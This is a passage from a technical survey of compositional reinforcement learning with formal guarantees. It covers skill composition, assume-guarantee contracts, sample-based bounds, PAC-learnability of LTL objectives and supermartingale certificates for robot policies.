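A single policy trained on the whole task needed about 30 million steps. The researchers call this comparison unfair because their method receives the entry and exit sets in advance.

They plotted the model's predictions alongside measured success rates and report a close match, but they don't give the final figures. If the predictions used true worst cases, the measured rates would usually be higher than predicted. We would expect a close match if the predictions used averages and the robot's actual starting states resembled the random ones in the tests. The match supports using the model for planning, but it doesn't show that the predictions are lower bounds.

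Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that saw only an image of its immediate surroundings. This time the skill for the lava room reached a success rate of 0.94. The predicted success rate of the whole route was 0.91, so the algorithm again switched to the longer route. Since 0.94 is already below the 0.95 target, no improvement in the other skills would have been enough. But 0.94 is an estimate from 300 runs, and its difference from the target is within sampling error.

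In a third version, the agent rolled a ball through the labyrinth by applying forces to it. The entry and exit sets were discs of half a metre radius, with a speed limit of half a metre per second. The system met the target after 450,000 steps, while a single policy failed to do so in 13 million. Random tests are also least informative about the worst case in this version.

The transfer experiment is the best test of reusing skills in a new order. The researchers built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and gave each skill the ball's position relative to the start of its own subtask, so that a skill for one room would work wherever that room appeared. The first labyrinth needed three skills and 150,000 training steps. In the second, the algorithm reused two of those skills and trained one new one. For the fourth, it found a plan that used only existing skills and predicted a success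 probability of at least 0.95 before the ball moved in that labyrinth.

The researchers report that measured success in the second labyrinth matched the prediction, but again give no figures. A new order of rooms can change how fast the ball enters a room and from which side. The averages used here might not remain valid after such a change, whereas true worst-case bounds would. So although these skills transferred well in the experiment, the prediction for the fourth labyrinth is not guaranteed to hold.

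The skills can come from planning or control algorithms instead of reinforcement learning, if they meet the same specifications. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points this out and applies the high-level model to a wheeled robot.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers call this kind of specification an assume-guarantee contract. It defines what a component must achieve when certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. For a skill, the assumption is that it starts in its entry set, and the guarantee is that it reaches its exit set with the required probability.

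*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) uses contracts for components that run at the same time, such as traffic lights at neighbouring junctions. Each light has to keep its queues short, assuming that its neighbours do the same. This reasoning can be circular. If every junction is already jammed, every assumption is false, so all the contracts hold even though none of the queues are short. For safety requirements, the usual solution is induction, which means showing that all queues are short at the start and that, if they are all short at one step, each light can keep its own short at the next. Skills that run in sequence avoid the circularity because each skill's assumption concerns only what happened before it started.

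Kazemi and colleagues extend the inductive approach to other tasks that a finite automaton can describe. They train each component in a game against an opponent that controls the component's neighbours and chooses the worst behaviour their contracts allow. Each component also observes its neighbours' progress through their own automata. For two components, they prove that the probability of both meeting their specifications is at least the product of the two games' values. They say the proof extends to larger networks. With nine components and a value of 0.95 for each game, this lower bound would be only 0.63.

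They trained controllers for nine junctions, where no queue could exceed 20 cars for 100 steps, and for a ring of 16 heated rooms. They trained one room controller in a three-room version and reused it, since all the rooms behave the same way. They estimated the success probability from 1,000 simulated runs at each stage of training. These experiments used neural networks, so the learned values may not equal the true values of the games, and the measured success rates don't test the bound itself.

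Klukas and Neary apply contracts to teams of agents with different abilities. Each contract belongs to a subtask rather than an agent, so any agent that meets its requirements can take over the subtask. The entry sets come from the team's automaton and labelling function. For each automaton state, the entry set contains every environment state where an earlier event could have brought the automaton to that state. This guarantees that the next skill may start wherever the previous one ends, but the set may include states that rarely occur and are hard to start from. The method also assumes that only one subtask runs at a time and that idle agents don't interfere.

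In one test, a king, a knight and a rook moved like their chess pieces and pressed plates to open gates for the king. Moves went wrong 20 per cent of the time. On the first route, the king had an estimated 0.01 chance of pressing a yellow plate and a 0.55 chance of reaching the throne, so the algorithm switched routes and later gave some subtasks to the knight. By the end, every subtask in the plan had an estimated chance of success of at least 0.98.

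On three other benchmarks, with five training runs per benchmark, all the teams succeeded in every final test. The estimates for learned skills came from 128 runs each, and Klukas and Neary state that these estimates are not certified lower bounds on the worst case.

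## What test runs can and cannot establish

Klukas and Neary estimated the success rate of each learned skill from 128 runs. Even if a skill completed all 128, its true failure rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent. If a fixed policy fails each run independently with probability f, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, we can reject any f that makes this probability less than 0.05. The largest remaining value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

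By this rule, some of the results in earlier sections are weak evidence. The ACQL policy for a robot arm succeeded in all 16 of its simulated runs, but a policy that fails 17 per cent of the time could do the same. GenZ-LTL's tests used 500 runs per formula, so a formula with no violations would have an upper limit of 0.6 per cent on its violation rate. However, those runs came from five trained agents, and a user will normally deploy only one. If each agent did 100 of the runs, the limit for any one agent is 3 per cent.

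A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so 300 runs with one failure give a bound of 1.6 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The bound also holds only if the designer chooses the policy before the test. If a designer tests 20 policies that each fail 1 per cent of the time, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a failure, so a clean record is weak evidence for a policy chosen because of it.

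### Testing ten skills separately

Suppose a task needs ten skills in sequence, and each has completed 300 runs without a failure. For any one skill, those runs support a success probability of at least 0.99 at 95 per cent confidence. But any of the ten bounds could be wrong, so to be 95 per cent confident that all ten hold, we need 99.5 per cent confidence in each. This lowers the bound for each skill to about 0.9825, and the product of the ten bounds is about 0.84. If the whole sequence completed 300 runs without a failure, the bound for the task would be 0.99, even though the robot performs 3,000 skill runs in both cases. Reaching 0.99 from separate bounds would take about 5,300 runs per skill without a failure.

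Part of this gap comes from the calculation rather than the data. If the skills' true success probabilities are p₁ to p₁₀, the probability that all 3,000 separate runs succeed is (p₁ × … × p₁₀)³⁰⁰. This is less than 0.05 whenever the product is below 0.99, so a perfect record supports a success probability of at least 0.99 for the sequence at 95% confidence. This calculation holds only if no skill fails in any run. Separate bounds are more robust, because a failure by one skill leaves the other nine bounds unchanged.

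Testing skills separately has the advantage that the results carry over to other sequences. Ten skills can form 720 sequences of three. Testing each sequence 300 times would take 216,000 runs, whereas testing each skill 300 times takes 3,000 and gives every sequence a bound of about 0.95.

This works only if the starting states match, because a skill's success rate depends on where it starts. If no starting state is more than c times as likely in the new sequence as in the test, the failure rate is at most c times as high. For example, suppose the robot started to the left of the button in 20 per cent of tests but starts there 80 per cent of the time in the new sequence. Then c is 4, and a bound of 1 per cent becomes 4 per cent. If the new sequence includes a starting state that never occurred in the test, there is no bound.

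### Tasks without a deadline

These calculations require every run to end with a clear success or failure, but no finite run can confirm G ¬blue. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 10 million chance of slipping into blue at each step. It has a 97 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests of 1,000 steps each, but its probability of satisfying G ¬blue, which requires avoiding blue forever, is 0.

"Eventually reach the button" is co-safe, so if the robot arrives in all 300 runs, the bound of 0.99 is valid. But if the robot hasn't arrived when the test stops, it might have arrived later, so the test can't show that the policy is bad.

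Learning is harder than testing, because a PAC guarantee requires the learner to find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. In the theorem of Yang and colleagues, the number of sampled transitions, N, may depend on the formula, but may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. N must not depend on the transition probabilities, because they are unknown.

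Under these rules, a formula is learnable in all finite environments if and only if it has a fixed horizon. The impossibility result for other formulas holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state. Alur and colleagues independently proved that some LTL specifications have no PAC learning algorithm.

### Two environments that produce the same samples

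The proof uses a pair of very small environments. Imagine that the robot is in a hallway with two handles, A and B, and must pull one at every step. Most pulls do nothing, but each has a small probability p of working. In the first environment, handle A leads to a room with a button and handle B leads to a blue room. In the second, the handles are swapped. The robot can't leave either room. The argument has four steps:

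1. Always pulling the right handle reaches the button with probability 1. For any policy, the probabilities of reaching the button in the two environments add up to 1, because each choice that is right in one is wrong in the other. No policy can therefore be within ε of the best in both environments if ε is below one half.
2. Until a handle works, the learner sees the same samples in both environments. If it has to choose a policy at that point, there is at least one environment in which it is right no more than half the time.
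3. N pulls all do nothing with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the environments, the learner therefore fails with probability at least half of this.
4. For the failure probability to be at most δ, N must be at least log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the minimum number of samples is as follows.

| Probability p that a pull works | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
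| 0.000001 | About 2.3 million |

The environment has three states and two actions in every row. Any N the designer fixes in advance is too small for some value of p.

The same calculation applies to "eventually reach the button" and "never enter blue". In these environments, the robot ends up in one of the two rooms with probability 1, so avoiding the blue room means reaching the button room. If the robot could stay in the hallway forever, it could satisfy "never enter blue" without learning anything. The running example would still be hard, because the robot also has to reach a button.

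Yang and colleagues extend the result to every formula without a fixed horizon by looking for a pattern of labels that a run could repeat forever. If repeating the pattern forever satisfies the formula, breaking off after any number of repetitions must still allow a violation, and vice versa. For "never enter blue", the pattern is staying outside blue, and the break is a step into it. They label the states of the two environments to match the pattern and the break, which turns the task of satisfying the new formula into the problem with the handles.

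They also ran existing learning algorithms in the small environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms needed more samples as p fell, as the theorem predicts. The theorem still allows for easy environments. If transitions are deterministic, for instance, trying each handle once is enough.

### Setting a deadline

A deadline removes the problem because very rare events then hardly matter. Suppose the robot has 100 steps to reach the button and ε is 0.1. If p is below about 0.001, even the right handle succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time, so every policy is within ε of the best. If p is higher, about 2,200 pulls are enough to find the right handle with 95 per cent confidence, and the learner can use this number without knowing p.

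Neary and colleagues give their skills time limits, so their specifications have fixed horizons. The guarantee does not cover behavior after the deadline, and a longer deadline requires more samples. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes tasks with a fixed horizon H as its standard case. For linear MDPs, in which d known features determine the transitions, it lists a sample bound proportional to d³H⁴/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling the deadline multiplies the bound by 16.

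The theorem also assumes finitely many states. A robot with 60 continuous sensor readings has infinitely many, so a deadline alone doesn't give it a PAC guarantee. The guarantee requires a further assumption, such as linearity, that links what happens in one state to what happens in others.

### Knowing something about the environment

A learner can also succeed if it knows the smallest non-zero transition probability, p_min, because it can then tell when it has tried an action often enough to rule out unseen outcomes. An outcome with probability at least p_min goes unseen in n attempts with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.01, 299 attempts bring this below 5 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for 300 clean test runs.

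For a physical robot, p_min might be the probability of the rarest kind of slip, which nobody knows. If the designer's estimate is too high, the guarantee is invalid, and if it is too low, the learner takes more samples than it needs.

Alur and colleagues describe a PAC algorithm for a learner that knows the transition graph, meaning which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In the example with the handles, the learner can tell from the graph which handle leads to the button. But a fixed number of samples isn't always enough, even when the learner knows the graph. Suppose either handle can lead to either room, and when a pull works, the good handle leads to the button nine times in ten and the bad one does so one time in ten. The two environments now have the same graph, and the required number of samples again depends on p.

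Another algorithm, discussed by Yang and colleagues, requires the time the environment takes to reach a steady state. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the recurrence time, a measure of how quickly a policy settles into satisfying the formula. Both quantities also depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

A learner can instead give a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 algorithm that stops after a set time and reports the smallest ε it can support. In the worst case ε is 1, a bound that every policy satisfies.

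*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) belongs to a different line of work, in which the learner starts with a probability distribution over possible environments. The paper reports better sample efficiency than a standard model-free method on specifications with finite and infinite horizons. These results are experimental, so they don't weaken the theorem.

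### Making late events count less

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition under which learning is possible. An objective assigns a score to every infinite run. It is uniformly continuous if, for any ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The learner can then ignore everything after step H and solve a task that ends there. If a program can also approximate the score to any accuracy, it can compute H, and the learning algorithm can run on a computer.

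Discounted reward meets this condition. With a reward of 1 for reaching the button and γ = 0.99, anything after step 459 changes the score by less than 0.01. The LTL formula "eventually reach the button" doesn't meet it, because two runs can be identical for a million steps without reaching the button, and then one can reach it and score 1 while the other never does and scores 0.

With discounting, the best policy may no longer have the highest satisfaction probability, as with the risky gap beside the blue region. The general proof is also impractical as an algorithm because it treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state. With three states and two actions, there are more than 10³⁵⁰ histories of 459 steps. For discounted reward machines, the product MDP can be used instead and is far smaller.

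Geometric LTL changes the logic instead of adding a reward. Each temporal operator expires with a fixed probability at every step, and the run must satisfy the operator before it expires. If that probability is 1 per cent, "never enter blue" applies for about 100 steps on average. With ε = 0.01, the proof gives H = 459 for a formula with one such operator and about 46,000 for a formula with two. The objective is learnable, but a robot that enters blue after the operator expires has not violated the formula.

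### Rewards that match LTL only in a limit

Some methods use a reward with an adjustable parameter ζ and recover the LTL objective as ζ approaches 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) converts the formula into a Büchi automaton. At each accepting transition, the run jumps to a target state with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. A run that satisfies the formula makes infinitely many accepting transitions, so it reaches the target with probability 1. The agent can therefore learn by maximising the probability of reaching the target.

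A run that violates the formula can still reach the target. Take ζ = 0.99 and a patrol with one accepting transition per lap. One policy always completes 100 laps and then enters blue, so it reaches the target with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Another fails immediately 40 per cent of the time and otherwise patrols safely forever, so it reaches the target with probability 0.60. The agent therefore chooses the first policy, even though that policy never satisfies the formula.

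Raising ζ above about 0.991 corrects this choice, but if the first policy completed 10,000 laps before failing, ζ would have to be above about 0.9999. Yang and colleagues note that a high enough value always exists but depends on the transition probabilities. For any fixed value, the adjusted objective is PAC-learnable, but the designer can't tell whether the best policy for that objective is also best for the formula.

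*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) avoids the parameter in the reward by using the average reward per step over an infinite run. It first shows that a reward based only on the current transition isn't enough. For example, if a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, never visiting can give the same long-run average reward as visiting once, because a single step doesn't affect the average over an infinite run.

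The proposed solution is a reward machine that records the transitions observed so far. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the run stays in a loop that satisfies the formula according to those transitions. Every policy that maximizes average reward then also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. If the transition graph is known, the machine can be as small as the formula's automaton, but otherwise its size is exponential.

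To learn such a policy, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the allowed error is 1/k and the allowed failure probability is 1/k². The failure probabilities add up to about 1.64 over all rounds, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every learned policy is optimal. This answers a question that Alur and colleagues left open, but the method gives no way to tell when that round has been reached.

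### Recent results on learning in the limit

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, obtain a similar result by guessing p_min. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and sets both the allowed error and the allowed failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the guess is low enough to be correct, and the allowed error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. After that, only finitely many stages can fail.

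The unknown stage could be very late. In the example with the handles and p = 0.001, the general lower bound on the gap is about 10⁻⁴¹, although the actual gap between always pulling the right handle and always pulling the wrong one is 1. The experiments were much more encouraging. On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the policies reached their final quality at a median of stage 2. On one benchmark, the algorithm found a good policy long before it could confirm that the policy was good, because its upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability began to converge only around stage 16.

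Chang and Bansal (2026) show in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* that Q-learning can converge to the true probabilities of reaching a target without discounting. The algorithm fixes the value of target states at 1 and of other terminal states at 0. It doesn't estimate transition probabilities, so a grid with 1,600 states and four actions needs only 6,400 value estimates, compared with up to 10 million transition estimates for methods that build a model. On standard benchmarks, the algorithm needed far fewer samples than the best earlier model-building method.

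The proof assumes that the agent can't avoid the terminal states forever. A robot that can stand still violates this assumption, so undiscounted Q-learning could leave it waiting in the earlier example. Adding a deadline restores the assumption. Merging each region where the robot could stay forever into a single state also works, but the learner must first identify those regions.

Convergence in the limit also doesn't provide a stopping rule. The published pseudocode for the basic version stops once every update in an episode is below a threshold. In the example with the handles, all the values for the hallway start at 0. If the first handle to work leads to the blue room, every update in that episode is 0, and the algorithm stops without having found the button.

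## Proving bounds for each skill and for the sequence

Test runs can't cover every state from which a skill may start, and they end after a finite time. A designer who has an exact model of the robot and its noise can avoid both limits with a certificate, which is a function of the state that proves a lower bound on a policy's success probability. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a certificate for reach-avoid tasks, called the reach-avoid supermartingale.

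### How the certificate proves a bound

The certificate is a continuous function V that gives each state a number, roughly a measure of danger. It must meet four conditions for some λ above 1:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every state where the skill may start.
- V is at least λ in every forbidden state.
- In every state outside the target where V is at most λ, the expected value of V at the next step is lower than the current value by at least a fixed amount ε above 0.

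Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor with a button in cell 0 and a blue region in cell 5. Each step takes it one cell towards the button with probability 0.8 and one cell towards blue with probability 0.2. The following V meets the conditions with λ = 16.

| Cell | 0 (button) | 1 (start) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

In cell 3, for example, the expected next value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, which is less than 4. In every cell between the button and blue, V falls by a fifth on average.

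The bound follows in four steps:

1. Follow V along a run until the robot reaches the target or V reaches λ, whichever comes first. If the robot reaches the target first, count the final value as 0.
2. The expected value starts at 1 or less, falls by at least ε for each step the run continues, and can't go below 0. The run therefore lasts at most 1/ε steps on average, so it ends with probability 1.
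3. Let q be the probability that V reaches λ first. These runs have a final value of at least λ, so the expected final value is at least q × λ.
4. The expected final value can't exceed the starting value, so q × λ ≤ 1 and q ≤ 1/λ. In all other runs, the robot reaches the target without entering a forbidden state. This happens with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

In the corridor, the bound is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, while the true success probability is 0.997. A steeper certificate function that triples from cell to cell is also valid and gives a bound of 0.988. The bound therefore depends on the choice of certificate as well as on the robot.

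The proof has no time limit, and its failure probability of 1/λ covers both entering blue and never arriving. It holds from every permitted starting state, as Neary and colleagues' theorem requires. However, the method can't prove a success probability of 1 when there is a forbidden region, because λ would have to be infinite.

### Training and checking two neural networks

For a robot with continuous states, Žikelić and colleagues represent both the policy and V as neural networks. They first train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the forbidden region, and then train both networks together. The training loss increases when V is above 1 at a starting state, is below λ in a forbidden state, or doesn't fall enough on average. The last layer of V's network can't output a negative number, so the first condition always holds.

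Low training loss isn't a proof, because training uses only a sample of states. A separate program, the verifier, therefore lays a grid over the state space and checks the fall in V at each grid point, with a margin that covers the states in between. The margin relies on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be the constants for the robot's dynamics, the policy and the certificate. If a state is within distance τ of a grid point, then:

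- V differs between the two by at most L_V · τ.
- The policy's actions differ by at most L_π · τ, so with the same noise the next states differ by at most L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ.
- V at the next states differs by at most L_V · L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ.

V therefore decreases everywhere if it decreases by more than τ · K at every grid point, where K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1). The required decrease is smaller when V is less steep, so the training loss also penalises steep networks.

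The verifier can't calculate the exact average of the neural network V over random noise, so it splits the noise into small ranges, finds an upper limit on V for each range, and weights each limit by the probability of its range. For the starting and forbidden states, it passes whole grid cells through the network as ranges of numbers to bound V over each cell.

If K is 20 and the grid spacing is 0.01, V must fall by more than 0.2 at each grid point. A 3 by 3 arena has about 90,000 grid points at this spacing. With the same range and spacing in each dimension, a four-dimensional state needs about 8 billion points, and the 60 sensor readings of the Safety Gym robot would need more than 10¹⁴⁸.

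When a check fails, the states that failed become extra training examples, the verifier makes the grid finer, and the loop repeats until the check succeeds or time runs out. A timeout doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, since training may have missed a valid certificate.

With a three-hour limit, the method proved success probabilities of 93.3 per cent for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1 per cent for balancing a pendulum and 90.4 per cent for steering around two obstacles. An earlier kind of certificate, which proves arrival first and accounts for safety only afterwards, gave 83.4 per cent and 47.9 per cent on the first two tasks and no result on the third.

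Žikelić and colleagues also started from policies with much less initial training. Verification failed on all three tasks when they kept these policies fixed and trained only the certificate. When they trained the policies too, they proved bounds of 96.7 per cent for the two-dimensional system and 80.9 per cent for the obstacle task, but verification still failed for the pendulum. A designer with a library of finished skills may therefore have to retrain some of them to get a proof.

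### CLAPS: a sharper bound and a sequence of skills

If each skill is guaranteed to succeed with a probability of at least 90 per cent, the guarantee for a whole sequence falls quickly as skills are added. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presents CLAPS, which improves the bound for each skill and then combines the skills along an abstract graph built from a SPECTRL formula.

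The improvement uses the fact that a robot needs time to get into trouble. Suppose V falls on average to at most γ times its current value at each step, where γ is below 1 and is not a discount factor. Then V/γᵗ doesn't rise on average either. If the robot can't reach a forbidden state in fewer than N steps, V/γᵗ must be at least λ/γᴺ when it gets there. The earlier argument then gives a success probability of at least

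1 − γᴺ/λ

V has to rise from at most 1 to at least λ, and one step can raise it by at most L_V · Δ, where Δ is the longest step the robot can take. N is therefore (λ − 1)/(L_V · Δ), rounded down. In the corridor, we can see directly that the robot needs at least four steps to enter blue. V falls by a factor of 0.8, so the bound rises from 0.94 to 0.974.

Žikelić and colleagues illustrate the gain with γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1. With λ = 100, the bound rises from 0.99 to almost 0.999. But the verifier can't certify a γ that low with these values. It sets γ to 1 − δ/λ, where δ is at most the smallest average fall in V it has proved. V can change by at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in one step, so δ is at most 0.5 and γ is at least 0.995. The bound is then at most 0.9963, which is still a useful improvement on 0.99.

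CLAPS works through the graph's vertices in an order in which every edge leads forwards. For each vertex, it stores the best proved probability of arriving there, starting with 1 for the first. The steps for each new vertex are as follows:

1. Take the earlier vertices with an edge to this one, and drop any whose stored probability is already below the target for the whole task.
2. For each remaining edge, train a policy and a certificate together, and use binary search to find the highest probability that the verifier can prove.
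3. Multiply this probability by the stored probability of the earlier vertex, and keep the highest product.

If the final vertex's stored probability meets the target, CLAPS returns the sequence of skills. Otherwise it reports that it found no policy that meets the target. By Theorem 3, any policy it returns satisfies the formula with at least the target probability from every initial state. The skills' probability bounds multiply because, as in the theorem of Neary and colleagues, each skill's bound holds from every state where the previous skill can end.

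DiRL's search could miss the best path because a skill's measured success depended on how the robot arrived. CLAPS avoids this by using a worst-case bound for each edge, which is the same however the robot arrives.

### Stochastic Nine Rooms

The test environment is a noisy version of the nine rooms from the DiRL experiments. The rooms form a square with sides of length 3, and the robot's state is just its position. Each step moves the robot by up to 0.1 in each direction, plus random noise. The robot must get from the centre of the bottom-left room to the centre of the top-right one without touching a wall.

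Žikelić and colleagues first tried to train and verify a single policy for the whole journey, but the policy sometimes hit a wall and verification timed out. They then used a small square at the centre of each room as a subgoal and allowed four hours for each edge. In the table, room (0, 0) is at the bottom left and room (2, 2) is at the top right. The last column gives each edge's bound multiplied by the best product for reaching the room where that edge starts.

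| From | To | Proved bound for the edge | Product from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 71.4% | 53.6% |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 61.5% | 44.5% |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 72.2% | 52.2% |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 73.3% | 38.3% |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 68.5% | 26.2% |
| (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 74.5% | 33.1% |

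The best route uses three skills, from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (2, 1) and to (2, 2). Its bound is 0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745, or 33.1 per cent, which the paper gives as 33.0. Going to (2, 1) through two more rooms would lower the bound for the whole task to 19.5 per cent. The simplest route, through the bottom-right room, has no bound because verification failed on part of it.

A proved lower bound of 33 per cent on the probability of success allows the robot to fail up to two times in three. The simulated runs suggest a much higher success rate, since none of the plotted paths touches a wall. But the paper doesn't report the number of runs or the success rate, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from a cautious proof. A test of 300 runs without a failure would support a much higher bound of 99 per cent, but the proved bound has no sampling error and covers every starting state in the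 initial square.

### What the proof costs

The proof requires a formula for the robot's dynamics, a Lipschitz constant for that formula, and the exact distribution of the noise. The state space must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. The designer must also know where the target and forbidden regions are, and the proof does not allow for errors in the labelling function. If the model leaves out a slippery patch of floor, the theorem may not hold for the real robot.

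Computation is also slow. Each edge can take up to four hours, so a graph with 12 edges could take two days, even for a robot whose state is only two numbers.

Higher success probabilities are harder to verify because V has to rise from 1 at the start to a larger λ in the forbidden region. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) points out that this forces a minimum steepness on V. The paper's solution is to train a network for the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to log λ. The table gives the lowest possible Lipschitz constant when the forbidden region is half a metre from the start.

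| Success probability to prove | V itself | Logarithm of V |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 198 | 9.2 |
| 99.9999% | About 2 million | 27.6 |

With the original certificate, moving from 75 to 99 per cent makes V at least 33 times steeper. If everything else stays the same, the grid spacing must be 33 times finer, which takes about 1,100 times as many points in two dimensions. With the logarithm, the steepness only has to roughly triple.

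The logarithmic version places a stricter condition on the average fall at each step, but Badings and colleagues found that the gain outweighs this in practice. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks and refine the grid only where a finer one could help. Together, these changes let them prove reach-avoid probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent. For three skills in sequence, each with this bound, the product would be 99.9997 per cent, provided that each bound held from everywhere the previous skill could end. The method still needs a known model, and the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

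### Rooms with unknown dynamics

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, by Florent Delgrange and colleagues, replaces the exact model with a simulator and a map. The map shows which rooms connect, but the transition probabilities inside them are unknown. The task is to reach a target room while avoiding bad states, such as collisions with moving opponents.

For each room and exit, the agent learns a policy for leaving by that exit without entering a bad state. At the same time, it learns a latent model, a small MDP whose states each represent a group of similar real states. The policy chooses actions based only on the latent state. Because the latent model is finite and known, a program can calculate the policy's value in it exactly.

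This value is useful only if the latent model resembles the real room. Delgrange and colleagues measure the mismatch by the transition loss L, the average difference between the real and predicted distributions of the next latent state. They prove that, from the initial states, the real and latent values differ by at most

L × (average episode length) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and the values are discounted success probabilities.

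The agent can't calculate L directly, but it can bound L from simulated transitions. It averages the probabilities that the latent model gave to the latent states that came next, and subtracts this average from 1. About 15,000 transitions, which must come from the policy's long-run distribution of states, are enough for an upper bound on L with a margin of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence. This is a PAC guarantee, whereas a verified supermartingale gives a bound that is certain for its model.

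The high-level planner then solves a much smaller MDP. Each state of this MDP specifies which room the agent has entered and from where, and the actions are the possible exits. The entrance matters because a policy may be safe from one door but lead into a bad state from another. The probability of a successful exit is the policy's discounted value in the latent model. Discounted values multiply correctly along a route. For example, leaving one room after three steps and the next after three more gives γ³ × γ³ = γ⁶. The planning problem grows with the size of the map, regardless of room size.

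Another theorem extends the guarantee from single rooms to the whole journey. It requires training to cover the states the agent visits when moving between rooms, and it adds an error term for how well the latent model predicts where the agent enters. The bound also contains a constant that is proved to exist but not calculated.

In the experiments, these bounds were too loose to guarantee anything. The estimated upper bounds on L ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 in a grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in the video game Doom. With γ = 0.99, even L = 0.32 gives a bound of at least 32 on the difference between two values that both lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 with episodes of 100 steps, L would have to be at most 0.00001.

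Part of the problem is how the agent estimates L. Suppose the next state depends on a fair coin and the latent model has the correct probabilities. It gives probability 0.5 to whatever happens, so the estimate is 0.5 even though the true loss is 0. The opponents in both environments move partly at random, so the estimates may be higher than the latent models' true losses.

The measured values are more encouraging, at least for Doom. Each row below averages 30 runs.

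| Environment | Rooms | Lives | Opponents | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 1 | 11 | 0.547 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid | 9 | 3 | 11 | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid | 25 | 3 | 23 | 0.493 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 25 | 5 | 23 | 0.567 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 49 | 7 | 47 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 8 | 0.893 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
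| Doom | 8 | – | 14 | 0.780 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 20 | 0.393 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The model is supposed to predict the discounted value, but its predictions in the grid were always too high, by a factor of about 43 in the second row. Delgrange and colleagues describe these predictions as consistent with the measurements because they lie between the measured discounted value and the success rate. In Doom, the predictions were close. The discounted values are much lower than the success rates because successful journeys are long. At γ = 0.99, a success after 133 steps counts as only 0.26.

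The agent needed only four policies per environment, one for each direction, and reused them without retraining in larger grids and against more opponents. A single neural-network policy performed poorly even in the nine-room grid. The reused skills succeeded about half the time in the 25-room grid but almost never in the 49-room grid.

### Certificates for endless tasks

A reach-avoid supermartingale can't prove that a robot will keep returning to a button forever, because that task never ends. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) introduces certificates that prove lower bounds on the probability of satisfying any LTL formula, including those for endless tasks. The noise can have any distribution, but the dynamics and the controller must be polynomials, which rules out standard neural-network skills. The certificates are also incomplete,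 so a controller may satisfy a bound that no certificate of this kind can prove.

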